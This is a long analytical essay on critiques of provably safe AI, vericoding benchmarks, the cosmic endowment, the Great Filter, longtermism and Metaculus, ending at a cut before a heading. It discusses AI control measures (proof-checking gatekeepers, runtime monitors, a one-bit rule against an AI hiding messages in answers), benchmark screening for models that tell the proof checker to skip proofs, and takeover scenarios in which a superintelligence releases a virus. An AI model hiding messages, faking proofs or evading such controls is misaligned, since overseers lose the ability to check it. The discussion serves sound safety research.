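NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021 with software that engineers had checked using a formal verification tool. In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson used the landing to show how little such proofs cover. The engineers had established that bugs would not make the program fail, but they had proved nothing about the descent itself, and a faulty transistor could still have stopped the computer. By Dickson's account, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 per cent to about 40. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, quotes and answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

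A proof shows what follows from a set of rules. For a program the rules are complete, because people invented the programming language. Dickson argues that biology has no such rules, and that the worst threats from AI all involve biology or human behaviour. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting data. A team at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain would take up about 1.4 billion terabytes.

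Omohundro, who has a doctorate in physics, replied that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models consistent with those laws. He is probably right about the laws, but nobody can use quantum theory to calculate how a virus behaves, and engineers mostly learn how materials behave by measuring them. A model fitted to measurements may be wrong by an unknown amount in untested conditions. Tegmark and Omohundro had listed bounding such errors among the unsolved problems.

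Imperfect models can still save many lives. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This supports using mathematical models, but a low failure rate is not a proof of safety. A hostile superintelligence would also search for weak points, which a river does not do.

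Dickson also raises a more practical difficulty. A proof applies only to a machine built exactly as the proof describes, and a buyer can't easily tell whether a particular machine was. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which eventually gives the attacker access. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each certificate to a particular device. A cryptographic key can show which chip sent a message but not what the factory put inside it, so buyers would also have to trust the hardware, as Ammann concedes.

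A lock would be a good first test, since it has few moving parts and needs no software. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of provable hardware include a lock that opens only with the right key. In an online discussion of the proposal, someone suggested terms for a bet on whether such a lock could be made. The sceptic would win unless, by the end of 2026, someone had formally verified the design of an unpickable mechanical lock and made at least three copies.

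### Cautious models and what they cost

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, raised different objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test software, and he likes formal verification. He attended the workshop where the 2024 framework was drafted and was offered co-authorship, but he does not believe its main claims.

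Hatfield-Dodds thinks neural networks are far too large to verify. Treating the numbers inside them as real numbers would simplify verification, but the conclusions would be worthless because computers round. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, not 1, and a large network performs billions of operations for every word it produces.

Omohundro and Ammann both accept this about large networks. They would leave the network unverified and put a gatekeeper between it and the world, a small program that lets an action through only if the network supplies a valid proof that the action meets the specification. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model used in the proof matches reality. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues sets a demanding standard for that model, which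 should include every potential future effect of the system that matters to the safety specification.

Ammann answers that the model need not be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. Suppose a self-driving car travels at no more than 30 metres per second, reacts within half a second, and has brakes that slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second. It will travel at most 15 metres before it starts braking and 75 metres while braking, so it will not hit a stationary obstacle if it always begins to react at least 90 metres away. The designers don't need to know the exact condition of the tyres or the road.

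The guarantee fails on ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. The car would then need 240 metres to stop. The designers could assume that every road is icy, but then the car would have to keep 240 metres clear ahead of it even on dry roads. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that models could be cautious enough to be sound and still precise enough to be useful.

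Ammann would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system if they differ. The main system could do anything from which this backup could still recover, so the verifier would need to look only a few steps ahead. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. This is slightly unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. But safety then also depends on noticing a mistake in time, as when a car detects ice and slows down. If the mistake lets a virus escape from a laboratory, no backup system can recall it.

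Dickson also accuses the defenders of promising a failure rate of zero. This is wrong about the 2024 framework, which accepts probabilistic guarantees, even estimates that become more reliable with more computation. The accusation fits the 2023 paper better, because Tegmark and Omohundro offered their method there to anyone who wanted to be sure that an AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons".

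Ammann claims much less. She thinks the approach suits electricity grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do. She doesn't expect it to keep an AI that could discover new physics contained. To stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, she would accept an answer only with a proof that no other answer was correct. The AI could then only give the answer or withhold it, which would convey at most one bit of information each time. This rule excludes advice, essays and most designs, since these have many acceptable answers.

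Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about well-understood systems when asked whether the approach is feasible, and about the most dangerous AI when asked why it is needed. He acknowledged that the two answers often came from different people. His complaint is still fair, because success with an electricity grid would show little about whether the approach could work for a superintelligence that can talk to people.

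### What "safe for humans" meant

The two sides also disagree about what the 2023 paper proposed for DNA. Hatfield-Dodds said Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he thought would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment on Ammann's article that he and Tegmark "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. He said they had assumed that a body such as a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and that the machine would refuse everything else. Another defender said the aim was to refuse certain pathogens.

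Neither side describes the paper quite accurately. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and that synthesis machines would not operate without "a proof of safety". Hatfield-Dodds applied the first phrase, which they had used about the design software, to the machines. But in that passage they didn't say what the machines had to prove, or mention an approved list. Omohundro's denial is hard to reconcile with their description of the design software, which would have to do roughly what he says they never proposed. The 2024 framework includes both kinds of proof, one that a machine can't make certain pathogens and one that the risk of someone using a given sequence to do harm is below a limit.

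The value of the proof depends on which rule the machine follows.

| Rule | A new virus that is on no list | Effect on honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse listed pathogens | Gets through | Small |
| Make only approved sequences | Stopped | Blocks most research on new sequences |
| Refuse anything that could enter a human cell | Stopped, if the model is right | Blocks some gene therapies |

A rule against making listed pathogens is the easiest to verify, but it would not stop the attack Tegmark and Omohundro described, in which terrorists ask an AGI to design a new virus. A rule allowing only approved sequences would stop that attack on any machine that obeyed it. But there are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters, so biologists would constantly have to ask permission to make new ones.

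The last rule in the table, proposed by Ammann, is to model how every protein in a virus interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, and to refuse to make the virus if any interaction could help it enter a cell. If a virus makes 30 proteins and human cells carry 3,000 kinds on their surface, there are 90,000 pairs to check, which is far easier than simulating a body. But influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell's surface, so a model without sugars could miss how they enter. A virus that destroyed the world's wheat could pass the test even if the model of human cells were perfect. Ammann admits that the calculations are too hard for now and that the rule would block some useful medicines.

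The critics were therefore right to doubt a proof that a new design is safe for people. The defenders are also right that a machine could follow a narrower rule, but following that rule would protect people only as well as the rule itself does.

### What undecidability rules out

People sometimes object that mathematics forbids proofs of safety. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Similar reasoning shows that no checker can always tell whether a program will ever do something forbidden. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then stops harmlessly if the checker predicts harm and does the forbidden thing if it doesn't. The checker would be wrong either way.

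This rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe, as Tegmark's group did for its binary adder. A gatekeeper can also refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof, so the prankster's program would never run. Omohundro similarly argues that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. However, the gatekeeper will turn away some harmless programs, and these may include the most useful ones.

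Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite and someone could in principle check every state. In practice there are far too many to check, since one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. For the same reason, a proof that a machine is safe may be far too long to find. Failing to find one therefore doesn't show that the machine has a flaw, let alone one that an attacker could find.

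### How well language models write proven software

The evidence is much more encouraging for software. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025), Tegmark and colleagues at MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation tested nine language models on vericoding, which means writing code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. They collected 12,504 formal specifications, the largest set of its kind. The foundation supports research on Tegmark's proposal, so it has an interest in good results, but the team published the tasks for others to use.

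For each task, a model received the specification and had to write the missing code and proof. A script screened the result for cheating, such as a command that tells the proof checker to accept a step without proof. The proof checker was then run on the result. If it found an error, the model was given the error message and tried again, with up to five attempts for most tasks and ten for the hardest set. The main results come from about 6,900 tasks in three languages: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs.

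| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The team usually quotes the higher figures, which overstate what someone using one model could expect.

The languages differ mainly in how much of the proof the model has to write. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic prover fills in most of the steps, and the model supplies hints, as people did for the binary adder. Dafny's whole numbers can be as large as necessary, but Verus programs use Rust's limited numbers. A signed eight-bit number, for example, can only hold values from −128 to 127, so the model has to prove that the program never produces a result outside that range. Verus is also newer, so models have probably seen fewer examples of it.

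In Lean, the model has to guide the proof more closely. Bursuc and colleagues think the score is low mostly because models have been trained to use Lean more for mathematical theorems than for programs. A person writing in Lean can also see after every step what remains to be proved, whereas the models typically saw this only five times per task.

Tegmark often cites a rise in automatic verification from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Both figures come from an easier test, in which the code already exists and the model only has to help Dafny prove it correct. The 68 per cent is for one model, but the 96 per cent is for several models combined. The best single model scored 89 per cent, so a fairer comparison gives a rise of 21 percentage points, which is still fast.

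The benchmark also shows that specifications can be wrong even in small exercises. The researchers inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had therefore correctly proved something that the task's author had not meant. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions were more likely to fail.

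Another benchmark, Verina, tested whether models could write specifications themselves. According to the newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), the best model wrote correct code for 61.4 per cent of the tasks and sound, complete specifications for 51 per cent, but successful proofs for only 3.6 per cent, with one attempt at each. GPT-5 later solved 14.3 per cent of the same set in the vericoding tests, where it received the specifications and had five attempts.

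A newer test uses tasks from curve25519-dalek, a library of cryptographic code that people depend on. Some of its functions take a human expert days to verify. Theodore Ehrenborg of the Beneficial AI Foundation presented the test in March 2026 (Lummis, 2026, *GSAI Seminar March 2026*). The seminar's announcement, *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, reports that GPT-5-mini reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs, or 26 per cent. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do much better.

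### From a code library to a messaging app

The encrypted messaging app Signal uses this library. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published in November 2025, Tegmark said that his team was turning Signal into "the first ever formally verified messaging app". By April 2026 the effort was called Signal Shot. Signal is a good choice because cryptographers can say precisely what its code should do, and because a single arithmetic error could expose private messages. The 65 proofs are some progress on the library, but the library is only a small part of the app.

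Even a complete proof of Signal's code would assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve, that the phone's hardware works, and that nobody is reading over the user's shoulder. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist. The app worked correctly when it delivered the plans to him, so no proof about its code would have prevented the leak.

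Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when he co-wrote the framework, has funded work on the physical side. Ammann reports that its Safeguarded AI programme is paying researchers to develop a language for world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty. In a comment on her article, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the framework was less than a year old and that ARIA's projects would test it. That was a reasonable answer in early 2025, but a modelling language alone would not be the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for. A convincing one would be a physical system that stayed within its proven limits while skilled attackers tried to break it.

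Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal has therefore gained support for verified software, but not for guarantees about what happens to people's bodies or societies. Hatfield-Dodds would welcome more secure software but doesn't think it amounts to a plan for AI safety. It could still contribute to one by making powerful models harder to steal. Aguirre's limits on computing power also depend on chips whose code nobody can bypass, so verified software could help governments enforce a ban on superintelligence even if nobody ever proves that a superintelligence is safe.

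## Whether the size of the cosmic future should set AI policy

How long a ban on superintelligence would be worth keeping depends partly on whether we count only people alive today or also everyone who might live later. Cosmologists can estimate how much room those later people would have.

### How much of the universe people could reach

The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use. It is much smaller than the universe we can see, because cosmic expansion is speeding up and nothing launched today could ever catch up with most visible galaxies. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) calls the boundary of the reachable region the event horizon, the greatest distance light leaving now can ever cover. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble telescope's deep images already lie beyond it, and we see them only by light they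 gave off long ago.

The size of the reachable region can be calculated from two distances in *A Map of the Universe*, a paper Tegmark co-wrote. On a scale that expands with the universe, where one unit is now about 14 billion light-years, light has travelled 3.38 units since the Big Bang and could travel 4.50 in all of time. Light that leaves Earth today can therefore travel the remaining 1.12 units, or about 15 billion light-years. That is a third of the radius of the observable universe, so the reachable region has about a twenty-seventh of its volume. Radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ of the roughly 6 × 10²² stars in the observable universe.

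Ships would reach fewer galaxies. The first two columns below give figures from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours*, as reported in a LessWrong post, *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*. The other columns are based on an assumed 100 billion stars per galaxy and ten billion people per star.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Stars | People at any one time |
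|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 80% | 762 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10²⁹ |
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10³⁰ |

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes AI as the means by which life could spread through the cosmos. He imagines small, fast probes that build a receiver on arrival, so their makers can then send the plans for everything else at the speed of light. He also thinks future life could get far more energy from matter than stars do. The Sun will turn less than a tenth of 1 per cent of its mass into energy before it dies, whereas a spinning black hole could in theory release up to 29 per cent of the mass fed to it.

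### A delay against a small gain in safety

The best-known count of possible lives is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes our own, and assumed it has 10¹³ stars. If each star could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ per second, each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people and the supercluster 10³⁸. Assuming a life lasts about a century, he concluded that each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10²⁹ possible lives. With ten billion biological people per star and no simulations, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

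The larger figure counts only if simulated people would have experiences, and nobody knows whether they would. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark worries that the cosmos might fill with machines that seem conscious but are not, which he would consider a waste of the whole endowment.

Bostrom concluded that these numbers favour safety over haste, although they appear to do the opposite. If settled galaxies supported life at a steady rate for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of the total. An extra percentage point of risk that settlement never happens would lose at least as much in expectation. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he judged that reducing the risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Cosmic expansion hardly changes this. The horizon comes one light-year closer each year, which removes about one part in five billion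 of the reachable volume. If this were the only loss from delay, the same reduction in risk would be worth a delay of about 50 million years.

On Bostrom's figures, a ten-year pause would lose at most a hundred-millionth of the future, and would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. If only people now alive count, and superintelligence would end all death as soon as it arrived, the same pause would have to cut the risk by about seven percentage points. Tegmark and Aguirre's case for delay is therefore far easier to make if future people count.

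But by the same arithmetic, a pause would be wrong if it raised the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, for instance by moving research into secret military laboratories. The size of the future makes it vital to choose the safer policy but does not help identify it. It is also a reason against a ban that nobody could ever lift, because Bostrom's definition of an existential risk includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential. On this view, the 2025 statement's conditions for ending the prohibition matter a great deal.

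### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

If a civilisation could claim the cosmic endowment, it is odd that none seems to have done so. By most estimates, a civilisation could settle the Milky Way in around 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age, yet astronomers see no sign of anyone. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everyone was.

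In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson argued that something, which he called the Great Filter, must stop nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across the stars. If the filter lies in our past, perhaps in the origin of life, humanity has been lucky and may have a long future. If it lies ahead, civilisations like ours nearly always fail, and ours probably will too. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) quotes Bostrom's two conditions for a technological filter ahead of us, which are that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers the technology and that the discovery almost always leads to disaster.

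That paper proposes engineered germs and uses much the same arithmetic as Rees's argument about loners. If a million people each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending their civilisation, half of all civilisations fall silent within about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ lasts 56,000 years. The weak assumption is that the danger stays constant, because a civilisation that found a defence or spread out soon enough would escape.

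Michael Garrett, a Manchester astronomer who works on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, proposed AI as the great filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that AI improves much faster than space travel, so a civilisation will meet superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. Armies may hand decisions to AI and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence may regard its makers as a nuisance and release a virus. He estimates that civilisations that use radio typically last 100 to 200 years.

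To check this against the lack of detected signals from other civilisations, Garrett used the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that have suitable planets, life, intelligence and technology, and by the lifetime of a civilisation. He set the astronomical terms together at 0.1 and the biological ones together at an optimistic 0.1. The number of civilisations in the galaxy is then 0.01 times their lifetime in years, or one to two for a lifetime of 100 to 200 years.

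Garrett's result is consistent with the silence, but it is not evidence that AI causes it. He chose the lifetime because of his theory about AI, and anything else that ended civilisations within 200 years would fit equally well. He also acknowledges that biologists' estimates for the chance of life and intelligence are many orders of magnitude lower. Under those estimates, the galaxy would be empty whether or not AI destroys civilisations.

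Hanson had raised another difficulty in passing years earlier, and the blogger Gregory Lewis developed it in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). An AI that destroyed its makers would still exist. If it wanted resources, it would spread, and astronomers should see signs of it or it should have reached us already. Garrett even remarks that machines would be especially well adapted to space. The nuclear war he describes could destroy both the makers and the AI, but his virus would leave the AI intact. Lewis concluded that the more one fears AI as humanity's main danger, the more one should think that the Filter lies in the past.

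Commenters replying to Lewis under another copy of the essay, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, suggest that a machine that only stimulates itself might never expand into space. One that expanded at almost the speed of light would arrive soon after its light, so its victims would see no sign of it until shortly before it reached them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that machines might send out probes and archives too quiet for anyone to notice. These possibilities allow for the idea that AI often kills its makers, but they also make the silence compatible with almost anything, so nobody can then use it as a reason to fear AI.

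Besides regulation, Garrett proposes settling other planets, so that a disaster on one would spare the rest. This would help against a nuclear war or a virus, but it would do little against a hostile superintelligence, which could send a copy of itself to Mars by radio in under half an hour.

### Whether anyone is out there

The lack of any sign of alien civilisations may need no explanation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each term in the Drake equation. In their example, nine unknown factors are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for all nine gives about 100 expected civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and a chance of less than one in 10⁴³ that there are none. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy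 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values make the product tiny.

They then did the same with ranges meant to reflect current science. The widest range was for the rate at which life originates, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average number of civilisations per galaxy came out at 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before considering the failure to detect other civilisations, they put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent, and in the observable universe at 38 per cent. Including that evidence raised the first probability to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which searches one counts.

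The silence also hardly changed their estimate of how long civilisations last. It lowered the median lifetime by at most a factor of about two, but the median chance of life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, because a surprising observation mostly shifts the least certain belief. This undermines Garrett's pessimism. The uncertainty of 50 orders of magnitude about the steps before us is a judgement, but the conclusion holds with less. It would fail if biologists narrowed that uncertainty to less than seven orders of magnitude, as they might if they found life that had begun independently on Mars.

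Sandberg and colleagues credit a similar argument to Tegmark, who also makes it in *Life 3.0*. He assumes no knowledge of the typical distance between civilisations, so he treats each power of ten as equally likely. The lack of neighbours suggests that the distance is more than the size of our galaxy, about 10²¹ metres. The observable universe extends to about 10²⁷ metres. Only six powers of ten lie between the two, while any number lie beyond, so our nearest neighbours are probably outside the observable universe. Tegmark infers that life's whole cosmic future may depend on us. The conclusion about neighbours depends almost entirely on how far the range of possible distances extends, which he has not measured.

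Rees is less sure. He has long supported searches for alien signals, but thinks the evidence is too thin to say whether life is common. He expects that any intelligence astronomers detect will be electronic, because biological civilisations may last thousands of years and their machines billions. If the figures were 10,000 years and one billion years, a random moment would be 100,000 times as likely to fall in the machine era. This is nearly the opposite of what Garrett expects, because machines that routinely outlive their makers should make other intelligence in the galaxy easier to find.

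Hanson later found a different reason for the empty sky. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that evolution had to pass several very unlikely steps to produce us. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long is a million times as likely to complete them. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future, and humanity looks strangely early.

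Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. "Grabby" civilisations expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new ones from arising there, so a civilisation like ours must arise before they fill the universe. The researchers estimate the model's three parameters from different evidence. They use the history of life on Earth for the number of hard steps, the date at which humans appeared for the rate at which grabby civilisations arise, and the fact that we see none for the speed at which they expand. If grabby civilisations expanded slowly, we would see huge altered regions, so they probably expand at more than three-quarters of the speed of light. On these estimates, they already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we would meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

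The model has only one date to work with, our own, and most of the puzzle disappears if planets around small stars turn out to be uninhabitable. If the model is right, the endowment shrinks to between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies per civilisation, at most a 140th of what a fast fleet could otherwise reach. Human extinction would also waste less, since others would settle the galaxies we left empty, though whether that is any comfort depends on what their lives are like. Even the smaller endowment would be enormous, so Bostrom's preference for safety over speed would still hold.

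### What survival so far can show

Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but that does not mean disasters that sterilise planets are rare. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) showed that observers will find a record of survival however dangerous the universe is, because only survivors can look for one. Even if such disasters happened every 10,000 years on average, the few observers who existed would find that their own planet had escaped them.

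Their immediate concern was the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth, or even trigger vacuum decay, in which space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads at the speed of light. Wilczek and his co-authors had answered in an earlier report that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions in nature all the time. Rees and the astronomer Piet Hut had examined the risk of vacuum decay in 1983. But the comparison with cosmic rays is reassuring only if such disasters are rare in nature, and our survival couldn't establish that.

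Tegmark and Bostrom first considered the other planets. None from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole, and we could have survived even if one had. This method does not work for vacuum decay, which would destroy observers at the moment they could see it, so they used the date at which the Earth formed instead. If regions of space were destroyed at a steady rate, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, before much had been destroyed. If the average interval were a billion years, a region would be about 150 times as likely to survive until a given date as until five billion years later. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such events strike less than once in about a billion years.

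The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent found a mistake in their first version, which had applied this argument to disasters in general. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he pointed out that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that hasn't formed, so a planet's chance of escaping asteroids depends on its age, not on the date it formed. They thanked him in the revised paper and used formation dates only for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet formed there.

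The bound does not cover AI that people build. It assumes a danger that has been present at a steady rate for billions of years, independent of human activity, and Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology. Their list of natural dangers does include a "hostile space-colonizing robot race", which would be AI built by aliens. But such robots could appear only once the universe was old enough to produce their makers, so the assumption of a steady rate fits them poorly too.

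### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk of an accelerator disaster at one in a trillion per year and called it reassuringly small. Kent disagreed, partly because such a disaster would also prevent every future life. The risk amounts to an average of 0.006 lives lost per year among the six billion people then alive, but 10²⁶ per year if 10³⁸ future lives were also at stake. By that reckoning, an experiment with a one-in-10³⁰ chance of ending everything would be as bad as killing 100 million people. Since nobody can show that any experiment is safer than that, all experiments would be ruled out.

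Many philosophers take this as a sign that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by vast values. One could ignore probabilities below some threshold, or hold that the value of additional lives has a ceiling, but both approaches have problems. A threshold would let a company split one unacceptable risk into a thousand steps, each small enough to ignore. A ceiling implies that, beyond some point, saving another galaxy full of people hardly matters.

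The objection is weaker against AI policy than it may seem, because the estimated risk is not tiny. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5 per cent, which works out to an expected 400 million deaths among the eight billion people now alive. The objection is stronger against someone who claims that a small donation to AI safety does more good than a hospital because it lowers the risk by one part in a trillion. Nobody can estimate such a small effect or be sure that the donation doesn't raise the risk.

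### Counting only people who will exist

Others reject the argument from large numbers altogether. On a person-affecting view, morality concerns people who exist or will exist, and failing to create somebody harms no one. Bostrom discussed this view in 2003 and thought it would favour faster progress, since people now alive can benefit from new medicine only if it comes in time.

Bostrom worked out the consequences more than twenty years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People now alive can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400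 years is about 40.

This does not make a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The threshold in Bostrom's simple model depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing, and falls to 33 per cent if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life. The only choices in that model are now or never, but people could also wait for the technology to become safer. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, the best delay is often a few months or years. He would usually move quickly until the system exists, then pause briefly to study it before releasing it.

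Even the improved model overstates the harm of short pauses. It uses the same 2.5 per cent annual chance of death for everyone, to produce an average of 40 remaining years. But Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population per year. If the danger from AI were 20 per cent, a one-year pause would have to lower it by about two percentage points to be worthwhile at the model's rate, but by only about 0.6 at the actual rate.

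Bostrom has not abandoned his earlier view. He explains in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he left out future generations to keep the paper short. In the discussion of *optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom declines to defend the person-affecting view as correct, but thinks it may form part of a better one. In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a call to speed up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His worry is understandable, since a chief executive who wants to live to 1,000 could quote the 97 per cent figure without the rest of the argument. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* reaches a similar result to Bostrom's paper, that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity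 as a whole should.

### Torres's critique

The philosopher Émile Torres, who once shared Bostrom's outlook, now considers it dangerous. In *Against Longtermism*, a 2021 Aeon essay, Torres objects that almost any present suffering becomes trivial beside a future of 10³⁸ lives or more. Bostrom had described the worst wars and epidemics as "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. Torres fears that people who believed this might excuse mass surveillance or even violence to protect the future, and would neglect the poor.

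Torres is right that the calculation itself sets no moral limits. Someone who relied on it alone could justify terrible acts, as believers in other utopias have done. But most people who care about future generations also accept other moral rules, such as one against killing the innocent, and Bostrom addressed his strongest conclusion only to utilitarians. The critique also leaves open how dangerous AI is. In 2024 Torres and Timnit Gebru argued that hopes of a cosmic utopia had helped to inspire the race to build AGI, and they urged researchers to work on systems with well-defined tasks instead. Their proposal resembles Aguirre's tool AI, although they reached it by rejecting the cosmic future that Tegmark celebrates in *Life 3.0*.

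### Who needs the cosmic argument

Of the main advocates, Bostrom relies on cosmic stakes most openly. Price needs them, or something like them, to justify a limit as strict as one in 10 million. Rees ended *Our Final Century* by suggesting that choices made this century might decide whether the cosmos fills with life or stays empty, but his proposals on pandemics and power cuts would be sensible even if nobody ever left the Earth. Hawking wanted people to settle other planets as insurance, and he warned about AI's danger to the human race without counting future lives.

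Tegmark cares deeply about the cosmic future, but his public case for a prohibition rarely depends on it. If superintelligence is as hard to control as he and Aguirre believe, the threat to people now alive is reason enough to wait. Their disagreement with Bostrom's 2026 position is then mostly factual, about how large the danger is and how quickly research would reduce it. A cosmic view would matter more if safety improved very slowly. Someone who counts future generations could accept a delay of several centuries for one more percentage point of safety, but a cure for ageing that arrived so late would help nobody now alive.

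## Whether a forecasting platform can date advanced AI: Metaculus

A ban on superintelligence is useful only if it starts before anyone builds superintelligence, so the case for acting quickly depends partly on how soon that could happen. In their 2023 paper on provable safety, Tegmark and Omohundro cited two dates from Metaculus, 2027 and 2032, as evidence that AGI might be close. Metaculus is a forecasting site that Aguirre founded with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin.

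### Forecasts as measurements

Metaculus opened in November 2015. Aguirre told the podcaster Filan (2025) that he started it alongside FLI because people who want to steer the future need to know what might happen and how their actions might change it.

In an early interview with Ronson, in *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, Aguirre described forecasting much as a physicist describes an experiment. Measurements have random noise, which scatters them, and systematic errors, which push them all the same way. More data reduces the noise, but an experimenter can remove a systematic error only by measuring it. When Metaculus users said they were 99 per cent certain, they were right about 85 to 90 per cent of the time. The site had recorded enough forecasts to measure this overconfidence and correct for it, which a pundit with a handful of predictions can't do.

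Aguirre also wanted to split large questions, such as the chance of nuclear war, into steps that people could forecast and later check. He hoped governments would use the forecasts to compare dangers. If AI were a tenth as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe, he said, work on AI risk should get about a tenth as much money. This makes the large assumption that money reduces both dangers equally well.

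### How the site combines and scores forecasts

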